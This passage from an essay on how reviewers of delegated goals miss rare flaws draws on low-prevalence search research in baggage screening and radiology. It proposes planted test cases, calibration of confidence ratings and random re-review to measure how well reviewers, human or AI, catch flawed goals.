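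The calculation for 10 flawed goals assumed that the reviewer still finds half of them. That may be too optimistic, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), which used an artificial baggage-screening task. According to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), the share of targets people missed in that task was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in 50%.

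Experts have the same problem in real work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that their practice had missed in ordinary work.

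The radiologists knew that the second session was a study, so the sessions differed in more than how common cancer was. But they would probably take more care with patients who seemed real, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation.

The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees goals with a badly chosen measure may still miss the rare goal that was wrong from the start.

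Researchers disagree about why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses that people could correct when given the chance, though Chen and Howe note that this chance did not help in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people at intervals whether they were still thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering explained most of the effect.

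None of these experiments involved goals. A manager who spends an afternoon on one packet is less likely to lose focus than someone clicking through 1,420 screens of letters. But after approving 50 goals in a row, the manager has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may still accept an explanation that would have seemed weak among known failures.

Adding more reviewers may not solve this, because rarity pushes them all towards the same mistake. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed 51% of those cells on average. A majority vote of seven people missed even more, because voting raises the miss rate when each person is more likely to miss a target than to find it.

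### Planted threats in airport baggage

Reviewers can't reliably tell whether they are missing defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and its work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. People who missed these defects were often highly confident, partly because they had run general checks that could not have revealed them. Presenting the agent's work better doesn't necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display that made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

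A more reliable test uses cases with known answers. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners at many airports under EU rules must retrain if they find too few of these images, and must pass a test before they return to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

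Planting cases can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters and mixed in extra displays that always contained one. In one experiment, this raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Telling people about their mistakes helped, but the planted displays worked even without this feedback. The paper also cites research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at airports that had not.

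However, when students were looking for both a T and an O and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at detecting the other. An organisation that plants only goals with gamed targets may therefore get reviewers who are better at noticing gamed targets but not other flaws.

Planted cases can also make people more willing to object without making them better at telling good from bad. Chen and Howe compared a single reader who saw many planted targets with the usual pair of readers who saw none. With images made to resemble tumours, the single reader found more targets, but the false alarm rate almost tripled to about 20%, and the single reader was no better overall at distinguishing targets from background. The readers were not radiologists, and there were only seven pairs. Whether more willingness to object is worthwhile when reviewing goals depends on the break-even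 condition. It might well be if a flawed goal costs $160,000 and a pause costs $5,000.

High scores on planted cases can also be misleading. Screeners at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied found 88% of the planted threats. But 34% of the images in a sample rated by 51 screeners had a visible fault or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, so some screeners may have been learning to spot fakes.

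Undercover testers got very different results in the United States. ABC News reported that airport staff failed 67 of 70 tests, and Fortune (2017) cited a source who put the failure rate in a later round at around 80%. These tests took place at other airports and covered the whole checkpoint, including the equipment and hand searches. Even so, an organisation that looked only at its results on planted images could badly overestimate its security.

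### Testing a reviewer of goals

An organisation with many delegations could test its reviewers with packets built from old delegations whose goals it later recognised as flawed. It would change the names, remove everything learned afterwards, and mix the test packets with real ones. The test packets should cover several kinds of flaw, and some should contain old goals that proved sound, to measure false alarms. The radiologists in Evans's study had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. Goal reviewers could likewise agree in advance to receive some test packets without knowing which they are.

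The results will be rough. A reviewer who finds 10 of 20 planted flaws might have a true detection rate from about 30% to 70%. The score will also tend to be too high, because the organisation can plant only flaws that somebody has recognised. If the reviewer is an AI, the organisation can run hundreds of test packets, but it should avoid well-known failures that may be in the model's training data.

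Planted cases also help an organisation interpret a reviewer's confidence. Epping and colleagues ran a contest in which 290 people judged blood-cell images, 20% of which were cancerous. Some people gave yes-or-no answers and others gave probabilities. Even after a first correction for each person's habits, the groups' average probabilities were too low. In one example, about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. After the researchers used images with known answers to correct the averages, the ratings missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% for groups of nine giving yes-or-no answers. So if the cases a manager gave a 30% chance of being flawed usually were flawed in past tests, the board should treat a new 30% rating from that manager as a serious objection.

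For real goals, the organisation can have a second reviewer re-examine a random sample, much as outside experts repeated the auditors' measurements in Gujarat. In the first example, 856 goals draw no objection from the principals or the reviewer, and 46 of them are flawed. A random sample of 100 would contain five or six flawed goals. A second reviewer who catches half of all flawed goals would typically find two or three of these and raise nine or ten false alarms. In about one sample in fifteen, they would find no flawed goals. If the second reviewer tends to miss the same flaws as the first, they will find even fewer. Finding no flawed goals in a re-review of 100 is therefore weak evidence that the first review works.

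The organisation should also record every objection, the principal's reply, any change to the goal, and how the delegation turned out. Goals that principals continued despite an objection are especially useful, because nobody can observe what a stopped goal would have done. If the principals in the example overrule 60% of the reviewer's new objections at random, 27% of the overruled goals are flawed, compared with 5% of the goals that nobody questioned. A similar gap in the organisation's records would suggest that its reviewer notices flaws the principals miss. In practice, principals probably overrule the weaker objections, so the real gap would be smaller even with an equally good reviewer.

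Such a record can also show that nobody is fixing the problems reviewers find. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US government's audit office, examined how the airport security agency used its own undercover tests. Since 2015, the agency's inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses to a process for fixing them, but by September 2018 it had not formally resolved any. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office should start work.

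The number of objections alone is little evidence of whether a review works. If a reviewer objects to 3 of 100 goals, there may have been only three flawed goals, all of which the reviewer found, or there may have been ten, of which the reviewer missed seven. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people looking for rare targets are more likely to miss them and less likely to raise false alarms. A reviewer who rarely objects can therefore seem precise while missing most of the flaws.

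Planted cases can distinguish between these explanations, since the first reviewer should catch nearly all of the planted flaws and the second only about three in ten. They can't show whether a reviewer who says nothing missed the flaw or noticed it and deferred to the principal. To find out, the organisation could have someone outside the principal's chain of command ask the reviewer privately how likely each goal is to be flawed, and compare the answers with the written reports.
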